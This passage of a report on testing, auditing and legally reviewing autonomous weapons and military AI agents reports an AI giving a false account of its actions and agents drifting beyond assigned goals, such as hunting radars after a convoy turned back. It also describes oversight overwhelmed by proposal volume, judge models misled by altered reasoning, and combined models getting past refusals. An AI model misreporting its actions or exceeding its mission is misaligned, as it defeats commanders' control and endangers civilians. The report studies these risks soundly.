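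The implied harm weight is the range of λ values consistent with the system's choices. Rearranging the earlier inequality shows that each engagement sets an upper limit on λ of (v − c) / h, and each refusal sets a lower limit given by the same formula.

| Decision | Value | Expected casualties | Opportunity cost | Result | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, last encounter | 4 | 3 | 0 | Engages | At most 1.33 |
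| Radar, last encounter | 10 | 12 | 0 | Holds | At least 0.83 |
| Truck, possible later encounter | 4 | 1 | 2.6 | Holds | At least 1.40 |

No single weight on each expected casualty fits all three decisions. The two at the last encounter imply a weight between 0.83 and 1.33, but refusing the truck with one expected casualty requires at least 1.40. Chan and colleagues describe methods that minimise the misfit in such cases. At a weight of 1.33, refusing the truck was a mistake of only about 0.07 units of value. An opportunity cost of 2.7 instead of 2.6 would remove the conflict, so a small error in the auditor's forecast is a likely explanation.

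A large mismatch between the fitted rule and the record suggests that the auditor has assumed the wrong kind of rule. Suppose the system refused to attack a target worth 100 with six expected casualties but attacked a truck worth 4 with five, and neither attack would have used resources needed elsewhere. If the system weighed casualties against target value, the refusal implies a weight of at least 16.7 per expected casualty, and the attack implies a weight of at most 0.8. No single weight fits both decisions, but a cap of five expected casualties per attack explains them.

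### Lawful-looking records and stated explanations

A system that had made 500 attacks in open desert without harming a civilian would have a cap exceedance rate of zero. But if none of its options ever endangered civilians, a penalty of zero for civilian harm would fit the record as well as a penalty of 100, so the record can't be used to predict how the system would behave in a town. The people responsible for the attacks may have assessed the danger carefully or not at all, and a lawyer would need other evidence to tell which.

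A system may also log a reason for each decision, such as "held fire because of civilians". The auditor can check the reason by rerunning the decision with the civilians removed and then with the opportunity cost removed. The next table shows the results for two systems, using the truck worth 4 and one munition. Both systems held fire in the original scene and logged civilians as the reason.

| Scene | Cap of 2 | Penalty of 1 |
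|---|---|---|
| Original: three expected casualties, four encounters remaining | Holds | Holds |
| No civilians, four encounters remaining | Holds | Holds |
| Three expected casualties, no encounters remaining | Holds | Engages |
| No civilians, no encounters remaining | Engages | Engages |

The logged reason is wrong for the system with a penalty, which held fire only to save the munition. Removing the civilians does not change its decision in either situation. For the capped system, the logged reason is correct but incomplete, because saving the munition was also enough reason to hold fire. An auditor who removed only the civilians would see both systems still hold fire and might reject both explanations, even though the capped system's is correct.

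An auditor can catch some false explanations by comparing them with the system's output. For example, the language model that described reassigning two interceptors had left the assignment unchanged. A false motive for a real action is harder to detect, because the auditor has to rerun the scene with details changed. If a language model gives different answers to the same input, as it may, the auditor would have to run each version of the scene many times and compare how often the system attacks.

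## Testing, run-time limits and legal review

Engagement records exist only after launch, so a military deciding whether to field a system relies mostly on evidence from trials. Because trials cover a small sample of the situations the system will meet, someone has to explain why good results in that sample justify confidence in the rest.

### Claims, evidence and argument

That explanation usually takes the form of an assurance case, which *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides into claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers observed, and the argument is the reasoning for why observations made under test conditions support the claim about the system in use.

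Suppose the claim is that a system operating in open country will never attack when expected civilian casualties exceed 5, and the evidence is 300 simulated missions without such an attack. Whoever makes the claim has to show that the simulated missions resemble real ones and that the tested software is the software in the weapon. They also have to address how the system estimates harm. If the simulator gave the software the true number of people near each target, the 300 missions did not test how the system behaves when it has to estimate that number from its own sensors.

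Richard and colleagues think the weak point is the argument connecting test data to claims. A programme can have clear claims and plenty of test data, and satisfy every procedural requirement, without anyone having examined whether the data support the claims.

### How many clean trials a rare violation needs

Suppose the system breaches its harm cap with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no breach in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

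upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Independent trials without a breach | 95 per cent upper bound on the breach rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A system that breached its cap in 1 per cent of trials would complete 300 of them without a breach only about one time in 20. A run of 300 trials without a breach therefore supports an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the tested system's breach rate. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials cannot establish that. Supporting a bound of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a breach, and even that rate may be too high for a widely used weapon, because it gives a 39 per cent chance of at least one breach over 500 engagements.

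Only trials in which a breach was possible should count towards the bound. If 30 of the 300 missions included a target above the cap, the bound for missions with such targets is 9.5 per cent.

A single breach in 3,000 trials raises the bound from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. Developers will usually want to fix the fault and test again, but the repaired software is a new version that has not been tested. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. If ten versions each breach the cap in 1 per cent of trials, the chance that at least one will pass a 300-trial test is about 40 per cent. Testers should therefore report the versions that failed as well as the one that passed.

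### Trials from the wrong conditions

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose testers run 2,970 trials on open roads and 30 in towns, see no breaches, and report a bound of 0.1 per cent. A system that never breaches its cap on open roads but does so 5 per cent of the time in towns would still pass all 3,000 trials about one time in five. A commander who then used it only in towns would face a breach rate 50 times the reported bound.

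Testers could avoid this by reporting a separate bound for each setting. In this example, the 30 clean trials in towns support an upper bound no lower than 9.5 per cent. Showing a rate below one in a thousand in each of ten settings would take about 30,000 trials in total, which is a strong practical reason to approve a weapon for fewer settings.

Repeating the same scene does not help much either. If testers run ten scenes 30 times each, and the scene largely determines what the system does, they have 300 results but little more information than ten trials would provide. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, repetition adds no information. Some systems that vary from run to run carry memory from one run to the next, so their later runs are not independent of the earlier ones.

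An enemy also chooses conditions deliberately. A decoy that fools the system in one trial in 10,000 may appear on every road once the enemy discovers that it works. Testers learn little from a random sample of conditions about how the system would perform against someone looking for its weaknesses, so they need to look for them too. Simulation makes large numbers of trials affordable, but its results are only as accurate as its models of the sensors, civilians and enemy. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has cautioned against basing tests on "realistic simulations", a phrase in the Geneva draft.

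### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents on testing military AI, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions, and that agentic systems weaken all of them. An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and often its own sources of information. The examples below are based on the paper's scenarios.

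| Assumption | How an agentic system can break it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two reassignments of units look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The system decides which sensors to query |
| The connected systems are known before deployment | An ally's system joins after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Small differences early in a run change everything after them |
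| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The system's memory grows while its version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The system reorders its priorities during the mission |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | A supply plan and a strike plan are each sound but assume different timetables |
| An operator can act as a control | Proposals arrive faster than staff can check them |

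The paper covers command and control, so its scenarios involve decision-support systems, and it excludes narrow rule-based software. A weapon that follows the fixed threshold rule from the radar and truck example would satisfy most of the assumptions, but one directed by a language model with a memory might satisfy few. Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from descriptions of the systems and tests, not from trials. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

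Objective stability matters most for a priority list. Agentic systems break a goal into smaller ones and adjust them as circumstances change. A system told to protect a convoy might decide to destroy the radars along its route, then keep hunting radars after the convoy has turned back. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents gradually departed from their assigned goals under pressure or over long tasks. They found no accepted criterion for deciding when a useful adaptation has become drift.

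Testers often cannot tell from a system's output alone whether its decision was sound. In one scenario, a system reorders priorities across several levels of command. It may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the new order would look the same either way. Testers can investigate by altering the system's memory while keeping the rest of the scene fixed. If a system that now ranks trucks above radars returns to the original order when testers clear its memory, something in the memory caused the change. Testers would still have to judge whether the change was justified. A reliable report that the radars were decoys would justify it, but a misunderstood order would not.

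Supervisability depends on the operator as well as the machine. The operator needs an accurate idea of what the system is doing, and the awareness, authority and time to stop it. These can weaken as the software improves, because people pay less attention to a system that is usually right. Richard and colleagues describe a system that keeps proposing new assignments for military units, so the number of proposals an officer must check depends on how fast the system produces them. A high approval rate could mean the proposals are good or the officers have stopped reading them. The paper therefore recommends recording rejections and the reasons for them.

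Testers could also put known errors into the queue. If officers caught only two of 20 planted errors, their presence would be weak evidence of control. Proving that supervision works requires experiments with people, so promises of human oversight are harder to verify than promises about the software. The paper does not assess how militaries could provide this proof because its review did not cover such experiments.

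### Claims that testing can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public testing practice cannot support broad claims such as "the system is safe", but that it may support some narrower claims if the methods mature.

A review may conclude that a system is acceptable for a particular role under stated conditions. Developers of automated cars similarly specify the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a vehicle. Such limits are harder to specify in war, where an enemy can change the conditions.

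Testing could also provide evidence about the steps a system takes to reach a result. A system might destroy the right truck after skipping the step that should have verified it, and a test that checked only the target would count this as a success. Language models can help review long logs of these steps, but they can be misled. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised false positives among language models judging the agent by up to 90 per cent.

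A third narrower claim is that behaviour varies between runs by no more than a stated amount. If a system attacks the same truck in 20 of 100 identical runs, a commander should know this before launch. The last option is to limit the claim to rules that software can enforce while the system operates.

Because the system may change in service, the paper also recommends setting an expiry condition for evidence and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Many of the proposed methods exist only in recent research papers, and nobody has validated them in military command and control.

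### Limits enforced during use

Before the weapon can fire, a run-time check compares each engagement the decision rule selects with limits that people set before launch, and blocks it if it exceeds any of them. If the check works correctly and a language model has no way to bypass it, the model cannot cause an engagement that exceeds those limits, even if it doesn't follow its instructions.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS called for a defined perimeter and for ways to deactivate the system in time. It also said the system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly, including through learning during use, without human intervention.

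| Limit | What the check compares | How harm can still occur |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The target's position and the approved boundary | False navigation data, or blast effects that cross the boundary |
| Time | The clock and the end of the mission | Civilians arrive before the mission ends |
| Number of engagements | A counter and the approved total | Each permitted attack may still be unlawful |
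| Harm cap | The casualty estimate and the cap | The estimate is too low |
| Human confirmation | A valid approval for this target | The person approves without checking |

Limits on area, time and the number of engagements are the easiest to enforce, because checking them requires only a position, a clock and a counter. They are also the easiest for a commander to understand. A harm cap is harder to enforce because it relies on an estimate of expected harm, and the check cannot correct that estimate if it is wrong.

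Casualty estimates that are right on average can still let through attacks that should be blocked. Suppose the cap is 5 expected casualties per attack and ten possible attacks would each cause six, so all ten should be blocked. If the software estimates three for half of them and nine for the rest, the check permits the five it underestimated. The engagement record would show 15 expected casualties and no breach of the cap, although the true expectation for those five attacks is 30.

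If the check added a safety margin of 3 to each estimate before comparing it with the cap, it would block all ten. It would also block some attacks that were below the cap, so someone has to choose the size of the margin. A margin is little use against a classification error. For the bus that the software labelled as a troop carrier, the estimate may be zero, and adding 3 would still leave it below the cap. An independent source, such as an up-to-date map of bus routes or a second type of sensor, would be more likely to reveal the mistake.

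If a person had to confirm every engagement, the system would no longer be autonomous in the sense used here. A more limited rule might require confirmation only near buildings or when expected casualties exceed 1. But this rule would rely on the same data as the harm estimate, so a school missing from the map might never trigger a request for confirmation. The developers must also decide what the system does when no answer arrives. If it holds fire, an enemy can stop its attacks by jamming the link. If it proceeds, the operator can only object, and jamming the link prevents that too.

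### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a legal and technical system for checking authority at run time. It covers AI agents in general, including autonomous weapons. The paper focuses mainly on what it calls the legal attribution gap. Existing protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical permission to act, but not who was legally responsible for it or whether that person had authority to grant the permission.

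Under the proposal, an AI system is registered as a "legal object" linked to at least one identified legal person. It is also cryptographically tied to one or more smart legal instruments, which are documents that software can evaluate. Before the system acts, the software checks the action against these instruments. They can include a clause that applies the legislation, regulations and court decisions in force at that moment. The responsible person can revoke the system's authority.

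For a weapon, such an instrument could identify the officer who approved the mission, the area, the permitted targets and the harm cap. An investigator auditing an engagement could then see who had set a limit and which version was in force. The instrument could also prevent a system from using a priority list that nobody with the right authority had signed.

The architecture would be much less help with proportionality, because someone would still have to supply the threshold for excessive harm. A false harm estimate in a signed instrument would also carry the same approval as a true one. Revocation is also difficult for weapons, because the message has to reach them. A munition out of contact would either have to stop by itself when its authority expired or continue under permission its commander had already withdrawn.

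Blycha and colleagues list a formal threat model and empirical validation among their open questions. Their proposal is therefore best treated as a design for recording and enforcing authority, and its reliability still has to be tested.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself and does not have to publish the result.

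For an ordinary bomb, reviewers can ask what the warhead does and how accurately it lands. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so reviewers also need to consider its decision rule, recognition software and run-time limits. Two weapons with the same airframe and warhead could warrant different conclusions if one had a harm cap and the other only a harm penalty.

Reviewers, like commanders at launch, cannot judge the proportionality of every attack in advance, but they can determine whether a weapon can be used lawfully and attach conditions to their approval. For example, they might approve a munition for use against warships in open water but not against trucks in towns. A commander may never see conditions that are recorded only in a file at headquarters. Building them into the run-time limits would make them harder to overlook.

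### When a change should trigger another review

The December draft recommended reviewing modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted the word "significant" removed because it could allow too permissive a reading. Without it, reviews would catch more of the dangerous changes, but a state might have to conduct a legal review of every minor update. The better test is how much an edit could change the system's behaviour, regardless of the edit's size.

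A new priority list can change what a system attacks, even though it may look like routine mission data. In the earlier example of a system that multiplies a target's value by its confidence in the label, a commander who raises the value of trucks from 4 to 10 lowers the confidence needed to attack one from 50 to 20 per cent. The system can then attack vehicles that it has probably misidentified, although its code has not changed.

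Requiring a full review before every mission would make such a weapon almost unusable. Reviewers could instead approve a range of settings, for example a value of 2 to 5 for trucks, a minimum confidence of 80 per cent and a harm cap no higher than 3. Commanders could then choose any list within that range. Testers would need to try combinations of settings as well as the extremes, because a cap on one kind of target can increase attacks on another.

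| Change | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| A new order or new values within the approved range | Check the mission, with no new legal review |
| A new type of target, or values outside the range | New review |
| A lower harm penalty or a higher cap | New review |
| An updated or compressed recognition model | Repeat the tests, and review if attacks or harm estimates change materially |
| The same software in a new kind of place | Review the conditions of use, and test there |
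| A correction to the display | Confirm that the targeting functions are unchanged |

Testers can compare two versions of a model by running both on the same recorded scenes. Suppose that, in 1,000 scenes, the updated model holds fire in 30 where the old one attacked, and attacks in 10 where the old one held fire. A lawyer most needs to see the 10 new attacks, even though the update appears more restrained overall, with 20 fewer attacks.

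Each update should be compared with the last version that passed a full review. If ten successive updates each raised the rate of attacks on false targets by 10 per cent, each change might seem insignificant compared with the previous version, but together they would multiply the rate by about 2.6. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified system and periodically giving it the same inputs as the system in service, which would reveal such gradual change.

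Testing an updated component by itself may not be enough either. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two language models each complied with harmful requests less than 3 per cent of the time, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and no weapon, but it gives reviewers a reason to test the whole system even when only the recognition software or the planner has changed.

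### The 2026 outcome in Geneva

States have not yet agreed on common rules for testing and review. On 21 November 2026, the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave its expert group two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that states will not decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until they have finished drafting it.

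The Convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the last night, the text contained only a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

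Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, which includes states that were only open to negotiating one. These states generally argue that the drafters of existing law did not have automated targeting in mind. The ICRC (2026) shares their aim and also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

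The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, and told a preparatory meeting in September that states should decide for themselves how humans control them, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye also opposed any step towards a binding instrument, according to another United Nations transcript. China and the United Kingdom took less definite positions in September. China supported developing rules within the Convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. The United Kingdom wanted to preserve the consensus that the expert group had just reached.

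That consensus was on the set of elements the experts adopted on 4 September. The set is part of a non-binding report, so it cannot create a legal duty to test a weapon, record its decisions or investigate its mistakes. The December draft had said that states "should" test these weapons and conduct legal reviews, but that they "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations. It did not require anyone to keep an engagement record.

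The wording became more cautious before adoption. On 3 September, the group's chair presented a revised draft, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), also an automatic transcript. The chair had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transfer because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Another paragraph had been cut to its essentials to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters", a phrase that may refer to the investigation mechanisms. This draft still included legal reviews. A week later, the chair summarised the adopted elements for states and mentioned risk reduction, responsibility and accountability, but not record-keeping.

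A duty to investigate would achieve little without a duty to record, especially for munitions that destroy their own records when they attack. States could address this by 2028 under the new mandate. Even a non-binding instrument could specify what the record should contain, and militaries could choose to follow it.

### The promises for Agent Network

National programmes are moving faster than the talks. In June 2026, the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) launched a project to use AI agents in targeting and battle management. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. It promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

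The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It is therefore a decision-support system, and the testing rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09 may not apply to it in the same way. Richard and colleagues had this kind of system in mind, and they cite Agent Network as a reason to examine how reliable such promises can be.

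The announcement is incomplete as an assurance case. It gives general aims, such as precision and reducing collateral risk, but no measurable claim, test results or performance threshold for stopping the project. An announcement would not normally contain such details, and the department may have them in unpublished documents. These details matter more because the announcement promises "aggressive timelines", and large numbers of realistic trials take time.

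A more specific promise might be that, in 3,000 independent scenes typical of a named region, the system never presented a strike option that left out a protected building already in the military's databases. Outsiders could then ask how testers chose the scenes and whether the software had changed since. The department would need to test the commanders separately, with planted errors and the same few seconds between options, to support its claim that they remain in charge.
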